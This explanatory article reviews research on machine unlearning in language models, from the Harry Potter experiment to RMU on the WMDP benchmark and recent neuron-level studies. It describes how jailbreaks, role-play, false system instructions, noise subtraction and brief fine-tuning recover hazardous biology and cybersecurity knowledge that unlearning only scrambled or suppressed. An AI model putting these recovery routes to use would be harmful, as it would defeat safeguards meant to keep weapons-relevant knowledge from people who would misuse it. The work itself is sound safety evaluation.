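Eldan and Russinovich claimed to "effectively erase" the model's ability to produce or recall Harry Potter content. Their main test used 300 prompts based on passages from the books. A completion scored 1 if it contained a name or detail unique to the series, and 0.2 if it only introduced a typical theme such as wizards. The average, which they called familiarity, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, equivalent to about two clear references in 300 completions.

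The probability that the model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22 per cent to zero, while the probability of "the" rose from 9 to 57 per cent. Scores on seven general benchmarks each fell by less than three percentage points.

The researchers found a few leaks themselves. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model still named Hogwarts, though it attributed the school to a "Harry Hex" series. They warned that their prompts could miss other ways of retrieving the knowledge, and published the model so that others could look for them. They also doubted that the method would work as well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names to replace.

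### Other people's questions

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) describes a search through 1,000 Harry Potter questions for those on which the original and unlearned models behaved most alike. The search found 103, and the unlearned model answered some of them correctly.

Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, gave the model ten simple queries and got two explicit mentions of Harry Potter. One came from repeating a question about the word "muggle". The first reply mentioned a "harry harris series", and the second linked the word to Harry Potter but named Terry Pratchett as the author. Ten queries are too few to estimate how often the model mentions Harry Potter, but the two mentions are enough to disprove a claim of complete erasure.

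Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined the model more systematically in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They measured its familiarity with Harry Potter at 0.09, 77 per cent below Llama 2's, while Eldan and Russinovich's figures imply a fall of 98 per cent. Differences in grading may explain the discrepancy, since Eldan and Russinovich checked completions by hand and Lynch and colleagues relied on GPT-4.

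| Test | Result for the unlearned model |
|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish and Russian | Less familiar than Llama 2, though both did poorly |
| Jailbreak prompts | Familiarity rose modestly but stayed below Llama 2's |
| Background about the books in the prompt | Familiarity rose but stayed below Llama 2's |
| Further training on extracts | Familiarity came close to Llama 2's original level |
| Trivia questions | About as good as Llama 2, and better on short answers |
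| Probes of internal activity | As accurate as for Llama 2 on easy questions |
| Comparison with telling Llama 2 to feign ignorance | Unlearning reduced familiarity more |
| Related subjects | Familiarity fell in four out of five |

The unlearning carried over to prompts that Eldan and Russinovich had not used, but it failed most clearly on trivia. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the familiarity score especially favoured this method, because the training discouraged the model from writing Harry Potter terms in running text and the score depends on whether those terms appear. A trivia question calls for a different kind of response, and in the two-choice version the model only has to write "A" or "B".

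The probes that Lynch and colleagues trained to find the right answer in the model's activations gave similar results. On harder questions, they did slightly worse than on Llama 2, but still better than Llama 2's own answers.

None of these tests included a model that had never seen the books. Such a model might also do well on the easy two-choice questions, where the wrong answers were less plausible. The short-answer questions give better evidence that the knowledge was still there, since their answers are much harder to guess.

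Results in other languages also depended on the type of question. Lynch and colleagues translated prompts that asked the model to continue a text. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that direct questions in Russian easily got the model to state facts about the series, such as that Severus Snape teaches at a school of magic.

### Damage to related subjects

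The general benchmarks had missed some of the harm. Lynch and colleagues tested the model's familiarity with English mythology, *Dungeons & Dragons*, the making of the Harry Potter films, *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Wizard of Oz*, with about 50 prompts for each. The losses were significant for mythology and the making of the films. Eldan and Russinovich had expected some such loss and assumed that further training on related material could repair it.

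Other unlearning methods can do much worse. Ko, Just and Fleming (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found that in the worst case the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7 per cent of their test questions, which the original model could answer.

### Microsoft's study of November 2026

Three years after the Harry Potter experiment, researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested newer methods in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026). Microsoft Research announced the results on 30 November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

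They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, on a benchmark called TOFU, which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because these authors don't exist, the model could only have learned about them from this training. They then tried to make the model forget some of the authors.

Two of the six methods work through the prompt without changing the weights, and they did badly once there were more authors to forget. The other four, NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU, change the weights. NPO penalises the answers to be forgotten relative to the original model, and SimNPO is a simpler version of it. AltPO also rewards plausible alternatives, much as Eldan and Russinovich did. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity on the material to be forgotten.

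The team measured success on ordinary questions with a score called forget quality, which is close to 1 when the model behaves like one trained without the forgotten authors. They then took 40 questions about two of these authors and asked each in eight ways: directly, through role-play, with a claim of authority, with false system instructions, as a hypothetical, as multiple choice, as a structured reasoning task, and as a text to complete. Another language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

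| Method | Forget quality | Recovered by multiple choice | Recovered by direct question | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 47.5% | 77.5% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 50.0% | 80.0% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 70.0% | 82.5% | 84.3% |

The highest figure, 84.3 per cent, means that 270 of RMU's 320 responses scored above 0.2. It is not the share of facts the model gave in full. Before unlearning, the rate was 87.5 per cent.

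The threshold is low enough to count some wrong answers as recoveries. For example, a model replied that one author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge gave the answer 0.739. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and found that the judge was right about seven. Two of the errors were false answers counted as recoveries, and the third was a correct answer that scored just below the threshold.

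Gupta and colleagues give no recovery rate for a model that never learned the facts, so it is unclear how much of the 84.3 per cent such a model would also have reached. Rates were also high for direct questions, which asked for the fact fairly plainly, so clever wording can explain only part of the contrast with forget quality. The rest probably comes from using two very different measures.

Translating the same questions into seven other languages appeared to recover far less. Only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95 per cent) counted as leaks. However, the team scored these responses by word overlap with a reference answer instead of using the judge, and gave no figure for the model before unlearning. The low rate may therefore partly reflect the scoring method or the model's weakness in those languages.

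### How the count changes the result

The team adapted its approach from *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), which reported very different results on the same benchmark. *REBEL* tested seven methods on a smaller Llama model with 400 questions. Plain questions recovered at most 4.75 per cent of the answers. An automated search that kept improving its prompts recovered between 8.25 and 60 per cent, but it could try up to 4,220 prompts per question and needed only one to work.

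The search also used the hidden answer to score responses and write better prompts, so someone who didn't know the answer couldn't run it. The problem is worse for multiple-choice questions, where the search reached 93 per cent for one method. Ten independent guesses at a question with four options include the right answer about 94 per cent of the time, so thousands of attempts could succeed against a model that knew nothing.

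*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) proposes reporting the highest accuracy that any of several jailbreak methods achieves, along with accuracy on questions just outside the forgotten topic. The highest accuracy is a better guide to the worst case than an average, provided that researchers also run the same attacks on a model that never had the knowledge.

A developer who claims to have removed knowledge from a model has to rule out every wording that could retrieve it, because a questioner needs only one. A low score on one set of questions shows only that those questions no longer retrieve the answer. For example, *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, after gradient ascent, the original prompts drew out 19 tokens of memorised text on average, while prompts that began or ended elsewhere in the passage drew out 35.

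Some benchmarks now test several kinds of memory separately. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can continue passages from Harry Potter and answer questions about them, and compares the results with those of a retrained model. It also tests whether an outsider could tell that the books had been in the training data. Pushing the text's probability too low can itself give this away, because a model never trained on the books would assign the text a higher probability. Only one of the eight methods tested avoided severe leakage of this kind.

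Rewording a question doesn't always recover what a model was made to forget. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a version of the model Yi-6B for which neither paraphrased questions nor a jailbreak restored the forgotten material, judging by the model's internal activity. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that unlearning shifts a model's attention away from key words in a question. If so, rewording would help only when it restores that attention, and it would not recover knowledge that had been erased.

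### The value of making retrieval harder

A method can be useful without removing anything, if it makes the knowledge hard enough to reach. Rybak and colleagues found that how hard it is depends on the method. With a method called gradient difference, a plain question never retrieved the answer, and 1,000 samples from an attack prompt retrieved it for only 1.75 per cent of the questions. With SimNPO, ten samples retrieved it for 18.5 per cent. Both methods would look successful to someone who asked each question once, but SimNPO protects far less against someone who keeps trying.

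The Harry Potter model also revealed less about the books than Llama 2 did when Lynch and colleagues told Llama 2 to feign ignorance. Unlike an instruction or an output filter, the change stays in the weights when someone downloads them. That is an advantage for an open-weight model, at least against people who only ask questions. Deeb and Roger found that further training can recover much more than questions can, and once one person shares the retrained model, nobody else has to repeat the work.

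## Scrambling hazardous knowledge: the RMU method and what remained

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the method that revealed the most in Microsoft's tests, was designed for more serious material than facts about invented authors. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a way to make a model forget knowledge that could help someone develop a biological weapon or break into computer systems. RMU scrambles the activations a model would use to work out its answer, whereas Eldan and Russinovich had trained their model to predict different words.

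### Questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge

In early 2024, governments and AI companies were building private tests of dangerous knowledge, each covering a narrow range of misuse. Li and colleagues released a public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover biology (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408).

A public exam on how to make weapons would itself spread dangerous knowledge, so the experts who wrote WMDP asked about nearby subjects, such as the background someone would need first, and removed sensitive material before release. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation behind the project, listed 4,157 questions in its launch announcement, also called *The WMDP Benchmark*. The published version has about 500 fewer.

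The benchmark is a proxy because it relies on the assumption that a model that does badly on the nearby questions also lacks the dangerous knowledge. That assumption is reasonable for a model that was never trained on the field, but less safe for one altered to lower its score, because the alteration may disrupt how the model answers questions and leave the knowledge intact.

Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25 per cent. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, then

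score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, scored 44 per cent on the cybersecurity questions. By this formula, it could answer only about 25 per cent of them without guessing, and about two-fifths of its correct responses were guesses.

### How RMU scrambles a subject

RMU needs two collections of text, a forget set and a retain set. Li and colleagues took the forget set for biology from scientific papers and the one for cybersecurity from material on GitHub. For the retain set, they used ordinary text from Wikipedia. They did not train on the test questions, so the method had to generalise from documents about a subject to questions about it.

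The developer chooses one layer of the network and a random list of numbers, *u*, scaled to have length 1. This list stays the same throughout training. The first loss term pushes the layer's activations on forget text towards a multiple of *u*:

L_forget = average over tokens *t* in the forget set of ‖*a*(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖²

The second keeps the activations on retain text where they were:

L_retain = average over tokens *t* in the retain set of ‖*a*(*t*) − *a*₀(*t*)‖²

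Training adjusts the weights to minimize L_forget + α · L_retain. *a*(*t*) is the list of activations at token *t* in the model being trained, and *a*₀(*t*) is the same list in a frozen copy of the original. The double bars with the exponent mean squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between two lists. The number *c* sets the size of the scrambled activations, and α sets how strongly training protects everything else.

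Suppose an activation list has two numbers instead of the thousands in a real model. Let *u* be (0.6, 0.8) and *c* be 10, so that the target is (6, 8). A token of forget text starts at (1, 2), a squared distance of 25 + 36 = 61 from the target. Training moves it to (5, 7), where the squared distance is only 2. A token of retain text also drifts from (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.9), a squared distance of 0.02. If α is 100, this drift adds 2 to the loss, as much as the forget term now does. If α were 1, it would add only 0.02, and training would do little to prevent it.

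The layers after the chosen one learned to process meaningful activations. The random target carries no information they can use, so the model tends to write gibberish when the subject is hazardous. Neither loss term refers to any particular fact. Li and colleagues changed weights in only three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers.

### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The table gives their results for Zephyr-7B and a larger open-weight model, Yi-34B.

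| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% |
| Yi-34B after RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% |

Corrected for guessing, the share of biology answers that Zephyr-7B knew fell from about 52 to about 8 per cent. Average MMLU scores dropped by only one or two points, but the losses were larger in virology and computer security, two subjects close to the forget set.

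The team also tried to recover the knowledge. An automated jailbreak search succeeded quickly on an original model but failed on the treated one. Probes trained on the treated model's activations identified the right answers little more often than chance. Based on an earlier version of the method, the Center for AI Safety wrote that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "altogether", unlike safeguards that only teach a model to refuse. But the paper also reported that further training on cybersecurity text could restore the lost performance, a serious weakness in an open-weight model.

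Later tests with prompts partly supported the claim of robustness. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on three families of models, and RMU was among those that resisted the attacks. Microsoft's results suggest the opposite, but they came from a model that had learned about invented people through brief fine-tuning, so the two studies are hard to compare.

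### Clearing away the noise

Each layer of a language model reads and adds to a running total of activations called the residual stream. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), Arditi and Chughtai found that in hazardous contexts RMU floods this stream with "junk", which makes the output incoherent.

RMU trains the activations for every token of forget text towards the same random vector, so the noise it adds has a consistent direction. Arditi and Chughtai found a simple way to remove this noise from the activations. The model then wrote mostly coherent text about hazardous subjects again, and a significant proportion of its hazardous knowledge returned. Since removing the noise taught the model none of the missing facts, the knowledge that returned must have been in the weights all along.

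Some of the knowledge did not return after the noise was removed, so Arditi and Chughtai divide RMU's effect into a shallow part, the noise, and a deeper part that remains. Training may have really removed the knowledge that didn't return, or it may have blocked it in some other way, since clearing one kind of noise doesn't repair everything that training changed.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) questioned whether unlearning differs fundamentally from ordinary safety training. They recovered most of the capabilities that several methods had supposedly removed, in some cases by fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject. They also found that jailbreaks which earlier researchers had reported as useless against unlearning could work when applied carefully. The knowledge was therefore easier to reach than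 the original tests of RMU had suggested.

These results don't mean that RMU works by training a model to refuse. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a search for a refusal mechanism in six models after unlearning on biology. It found a clear one in only one model, which had been treated with a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU. Switching the mechanism off reduced that model's refusals from 98 per cent to zero. In the other five, including the one treated with ordinary RMU, the low scores probably had a different cause. A developer who looks only for refusals could easily conclude that knowledge is missing when it has only been scrambled.

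### Two ways of marking the same exam

Researchers have since published many other unlearning methods, and many of the treated models are free to download. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap examined a large group of these models through the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog on 23 November 2026, they concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

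Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reported that the researchers used the 1,987 cybersecurity questions from WMDP and 23 public models. In the standard test, a model sees a question with four options labelled A to D, and its answer is the letter to which it gives the highest probability. The models seemed to have forgotten the subject by this measure, since their accuracy fell towards the level of guessing while their general performance held up.

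Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the four answers, without the letters. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

The two measures can give different results for the same question. Suppose a model has been trained to forget botany and someone asks it which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis. The probabilities below are invented.

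| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| A. Oxygen | 27% | 0.5% |
| B. Carbon dioxide | 24% | 3.0% |
| C. Nitrogen | 25% | 0.2% |
| D. Hydrogen | 24% | 0.1% |

The standard test marks the model wrong because A is the most probable letter. On the text measure, carbon dioxide is six times as probable as the next answer, which shows that the model still associates it with photosynthesis. To choose a letter, the model also has to match what it knows to one of four labels. Noise could plausibly disrupt this step while leaving the association intact.

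A model can rank the right answer first without having the relevant knowledge. Random ranking would put the right answer first a quarter of the time, and a model that had not been trained on cybersecurity material might do better if some of the wrong answers were implausible. The fairest comparison would be with a retrained reference model. Still, it would be surprising for so many models to rank the right answer first on more than half of the questions by luck.

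The count of 14 also does not measure how much the remaining nine models retained. A model that ranked the right answer first on 45 per cent of the questions would not be counted among the 14, but it could still hold much of what it was supposed to forget.

### Noise at the start and suppression at the end

To find out how the methods lowered the scores, Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons before and after unlearning. In the part of the network they studied, each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activation:

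contribution of neuron *i* = *a*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ

The neuron adds the list *w*ᵢ multiplied by its activation *a*ᵢ. If *a*ᵢ becomes 50 times as large, the neuron adds 50 times as much of the same thing.

The methods with the best results on the standard test worked like a backdoor, which is a behaviour that training has tied to a particular trigger, in this case text about cybersecurity. According to Infobae, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on such text after unlearning, but remained only weakly active on other text. Their output added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer. Arditi and Chughtai had found much the same effect in RMU two years earlier.

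With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to make a model's safeguards survive later fine-tuning), the model instead appeared to work out the right answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026, roughly "Anthropic exposes AI's fake forgetting") that neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times more active, and that with TAR the increase could reach several hundred times. Because these neurons respond to everything, the damage also reached text unrelated to cybersecurity.

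Late suppression resembles a trained refusal because the model computes an answer but doesn't output it. Noise interferes earlier, before the model has computed an answer, so it may look more like missing knowledge to someone who examines only the later layers. In both cases, the facts could still be in the weights despite a low score.

### Restoring a few dozen neurons

If a small set of altered neurons causes the apparent forgetting, undoing the changes to those neurons should bring the answers back. Shone and Dunlap tried this on several of the models. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, and 新智元 reports that after restoring a few dozen of them, roughly one in ten thousand, some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Restoring neurons chosen at random had almost no effect.

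Comparison with the random neurons, which serve as a control, shows that the improvement in the model's answers depends on which neurons the researchers restore, not just on partly returning to the original model.

The experiment is an imperfect test of removal because it uses the original model to repair the treated one, so the restored neurons could in principle carry some of the missing knowledge. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. It found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, between 44 and 273 for 15 of the 18 facts tested, according to 新智元. A few dozen neurons could hardly store the answers to a large number of cybersecurity questions, but they could easily produce noise that blocks those answers.

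Another experiment didn't rely on the original neurons in this way. Unlearning had shifted the models' internal activity in a common direction on cybersecurity questions. When Shone and Dunlap removed only that shift for two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent.

These starting figures are all below half. If they refer to the same questions as the count of 14, the K-FADE and CUT models were among the nine that seemed to have forgotten most of their answers, and more than 14 models only hid their knowledge. The business magazine Inc. Russia points out that the recovery was incomplete. It is unclear whether the unrecovered knowledge was gone from the models.

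The companion study also suggests what happens when a model really loses access to a fact. When the researchers interfered with the neurons that a model used to recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez. The model had filled the gap with an answer that fitted the remaining clues. The 14 unlearned models, by contrast, kept the same preferred answer in most cases where the original model had been right.

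### Why the test can reward hiding

Shone and Dunlap suggest that a method which truly erased the forget set might do badly on today's tests. This is because researchers using WMDP train a model to forget one collection of documents and then test it on the whole field.

Suppose the forget set explains how one old computer worm spread, and a test question concerns a different worm that the model read about elsewhere. If a method removed exactly what the forget set had taught, the model would still answer correctly, as would a reference model retrained without the forget set. To get the question wrong, the treated model has to react to the subject as a whole, and a switch triggered by cybersecurity text does this very well. The methods that generalise best from the documents to the questions are therefore likely to be those that teach the model to recognise the subject.

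This is the gap between untraining and unlearning that Triantafillou and colleagues describe. Shone and Dunlap doubt that a finished model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that the forget set doesn't contain. They propose separating dangerous knowledge from the rest during training. Other researchers have used WMDP to test data filtering.

Overlap between subjects makes precise removal harder still. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model produce the name "John" both when the question is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools could also damage its knowledge of the Bible. A neuron can add a single concept, such as a common name, to answers in many fields, even though the two studies found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts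 at the same moment in only about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* also points out that the same information can be useful to both defenders and attackers. Better methods would not solve this problem, because removing every fact that might contribute to an attack would make the model useless to a network administrator trying to stop one.

### How far the findings reach

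The multiple-choice result concerns what remains in the weights, and does not show that a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. An attacker would need a model that can plan, write working code and correct its mistakes, and Shone and Dunlap did not test whether the 14 models could do this. A model might rank the right answer first and still write nonsense when asked to explain it, particularly if noise disrupts its writing.

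The 23 models were public research versions, not commercial products, and none were Anthropic's. They also represent particular methods applied to one subject. As Inc. Russia notes, the study does not prove that complete removal is impossible in every model.

Scrambling can still be useful protection for a hosted model. Someone who can only exchange messages with the model cannot restore its neurons or subtract noise from its activations, and Jang and colleagues' results suggest that prompts alone may be largely ineffective against RMU. If the provider also sells fine-tuning, a customer's training can undo the scrambling. Li and colleagues suggested repeating the unlearning after each customer's fine-tuning, before making the fine-tuned copy available.

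An open-weight developer has no such second chance, because a skilled user can find the noise in a downloaded model's activations and remove it.

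## Testing whether facts have left the weights

To undo RMU, researchers first had to work out how it hid the knowledge. Deeb and Roger wanted a test that would work on any unlearning method, even one the tester didn't understand.

### Two groups of independent facts

Deeb and Roger try to make a model forget two groups of facts, T and V, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help in guessing the other. They then retrain the model on T and test it on V with four-option questions. If it scores well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, it must have kept the facts in V. Retraining on T can bring these facts back because the unlearning method treated both groups together. If the method taught the model to avoid giving dates, or added noise whenever a historical event came up, undoing this for the events in T will probably undo it for those in V too.

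Earlier relearning tests often counted the training steps a model needed to regain its score, but nobody knew how few steps would prove that the knowledge was still in the weights. Testers also had to keep the retraining short to avoid teaching the answers. Deeb and Roger used facts that were independent of one another, so they could retrain a model on 628 questions without teaching it the answers to the other 157, which they used as the test.

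They used four sets of facts, mainly with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.

| Dataset | Content | When the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into broad subject areas | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of people with randomly generated names | Fine-tuning by the researchers |

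WMDP had to be filtered heavily because many of its questions overlapped. For instance, two were about the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee.

The team tested RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set) and training on wrong answers. They applied these methods to facts written as plain sentences, but retrained and tested the models with multiple-choice questions, since a method should erase a fact in every format. For the main results, they used only models that lost at most 5 per cent of their accuracy on the retain set.

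### Measuring how much returns

The recovered share corrects accuracy after retraining for lucky guesses:

recovered share = (accuracy after retraining − chance) ÷ (original accuracy − chance)

Suppose a model originally answered 65 per cent of four-option questions correctly and answers 60 per cent correctly after unlearning and retraining. Chance is 25 per cent, so the recovered share is (60 − 25) ÷ (65 − 25), or 87.5 per cent.

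Deeb and Roger instead divided the treated model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, without subtracting chance. If the original model's accuracy after retraining were 65 per cent, their ratio in this example would be 92 per cent. A model that had lost every fact would still score 38 per cent by guessing.

For facts learned in pretraining, their ratio was at least 88 per cent with every method. If the original accuracy was 65 per cent, a ratio of 88 per cent would mean a recovered share of about 80 per cent, so most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the version of Zephyr-7B that the inventors of RMU had published. Shone and Dunlap later found similarly that most of 23 unlearned models still contained knowledge that seemed to have been removed.

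Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years dataset so strongly that it ruined the model for other purposes, with accuracy on the retain set falling to 25 per cent. Retraining still brought back many of the dates.

### Invented birthdays

With the invented birthdays, Deeb and Roger's ratio was still high for RMU but fell below 35 per cent for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. To check that the facts were independent, the researchers had also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best score was 31.2 per cent, slightly above chance, perhaps because they took the highest of several results. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a ratio of 35 per cent means an accuracy of about 35 per cent, which is not much better than the score of the model that had never seen them. The two methods may therefore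 have removed most of the birthdays.

An earlier version of the study reported that these birthdays could be recovered too. After a reviewer's question, Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and correcting this changed the result. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Tests on invented facts, such as those about the invented authors in TOFU that Microsoft's study used, may therefore overstate how thoroughly an unlearning method removes knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger have shown this for only one dataset.

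They also checked whether their test could find facts that were certainly present. They fine-tuned the first half of a model's layers until the model answered 98 per cent of the birthday questions correctly, then trained only the second half to withhold some of the answers. The first half couldn't change during the second step, so it still held the facts. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining raised it to 83 per cent, a recovered share of 79 per cent.

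### Why unrelated training brings facts back

The facts in T and V share little except their form, but that may be enough for retraining on T to restore those in V. Earlier researchers had concluded that retraining restores more when its subject is close to the forgotten one. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that the retraining sets differed in size, so the models had trained on some of them for more steps. When they allowed the same number of steps for every set and took the best result from each, most of the difference between close and distant subjects disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, retraining on the filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as retraining on passages about Harry Potter.

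They then made a Llama 2 model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. They measured how alike two sentences were by counting single-character changes:

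similarity = 1 − (changes needed to turn one sentence into the other ÷ length of the longer sentence)

The questions about different authors had an average similarity to the test of 0.45, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors. In one comparison, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors restored none of the names, even though the training text contained them. Training on questions about different authors restored names after only a few updates.

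The two sets differed in more than wording. A question about an author's birthplace goes from the name to a fact, while the test goes from facts to the name, and training in one direction may not help with the other. Even so, the result suggests that unlearning had partly taught the model not to complete a certain kind of sentence. The team proposes rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning, and reports that this makes relearning less effective and damages the model less.

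Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied how unrelated training affects the weights. They used two-layer networks small enough for a person to read the knowledge directly from the weights. Each network receives a list of true-or-false values and should answer "yes" if every value in at least one of several groups is true. Each group stands for one concept.

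Researchers made networks stop recognising one group and then trained them only on the others. They counted the group as recovered if a network recognised it at least 80 per cent of the time within 60 passes through the data. Networks recovered the group in 46 per cent of runs after gradient ascent, which had left the original pattern of weights almost intact. They recovered it in 83 per cent of runs after task-vector erasure, which works out how the weights would change if the network learned more about the group and applies the opposite change. They never recovered it after distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one on permitted data.

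To see whether retraining reversed the erasure or changed the weights at random, Kodama and colleagues compared two changes. Let *d*₀ be the change that would return the erased weights to their original values, and *d* the change that retraining made. Then

parallel fraction = length of the part of *d* that lies along *d*₀ ÷ length of *d*

If *d*₀ is (3, 4) and *d* is (2, 2), the part of the change along *d*₀ has length 2.80 and the whole change has length 2.83, so the fraction is 0.99. For random changes to four weights, the fraction would average about 0.42. After unrelated training, the task-vector networks had average fractions between 0.96 and 1.00. The fraction doesn't show whether the weights moved back or further away. The missing concept usually returned, though, so they had probably moved back.

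Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They divided the model's internal activity on the forget set into directions and ranked these by how much the activity varied along each. The few directions with the most variation are common to many texts. Unlearning mainly changed these, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change. In their simplified mathematical account, the share of the change that relearning reverses along one direction is about

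1 − e^(−*c* · *s* · *n*),

where *s* is the variance along that direction, *n* the number of relearning steps and *c* a constant. If *c* · *s* · *n* is 3, relearning reverses 95 per cent of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3 per cent in the same number of steps. On this account, facts return easily because unlearning mostly changes what they share with other facts, and almost any similar training text repairs that.

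### When a suppressed feature stays lost

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a case where the success of a repair depended on which parts of the network had changed. Their small network compresses 16 numbers into four and then reconstructs the 16. They trained it to stop reporting one of them, which they call B. The network computes a score *s* for B from the compressed numbers, adds a fixed number *b*, called a bias, and reports

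output = ReLU(*s* + *b*).

Suppose the score is 0.5 when B is present and 0.2 when it is absent. With a bias of −0.6, both outputs are zero and B seems to be gone. With a bias of −0.3, the outputs are 0.2 and 0, so the network can detect B again.

The team measured detection by the chance that an input containing B gets a higher output than one without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. When suppression had changed only the output stage, restoring the old bias raised this figure from 0.505 to 0.815. The repair was incomplete, since at a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent the network detected only 35.5 per cent of the inputs that contained B.

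Another edit turned negative scores into positive ones. The output rose again, but usually more when B was absent, and the detection figure fell to 0.159. A recovery test therefore has to check that the answers are right, not merely that the model has started answering.

When training could also change the compression stage, B's contribution to the compressed numbers shrank by about 99 per cent. Restoring the bias then gave only 0.501, and a linear probe gave only 0.511. More flexible probes still detected traces of B, so a repair can fail completely while some of the information remains.

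### Restored features and rounded weights

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 12 unlearning methods to make image classifiers forget one class of pictures, such as birds, and then tried to restore the lost knowledge. They took the features linked to that class from the original model's internal activity, amplified them and added them to the treated model's activity. For eight of the methods, this raised accuracy on the forgotten class above 80 per cent in at least one of the layers tested. For a method that resets whole layers, accuracy stayed at zero throughout.

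One of the eight retrained a pretrained model without any pictures of the forgotten class. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the relevant features in pretraining. That is plausible, but the added features, like the neurons that Shone and Dunlap restored, could supply some of what the test appears to recover.

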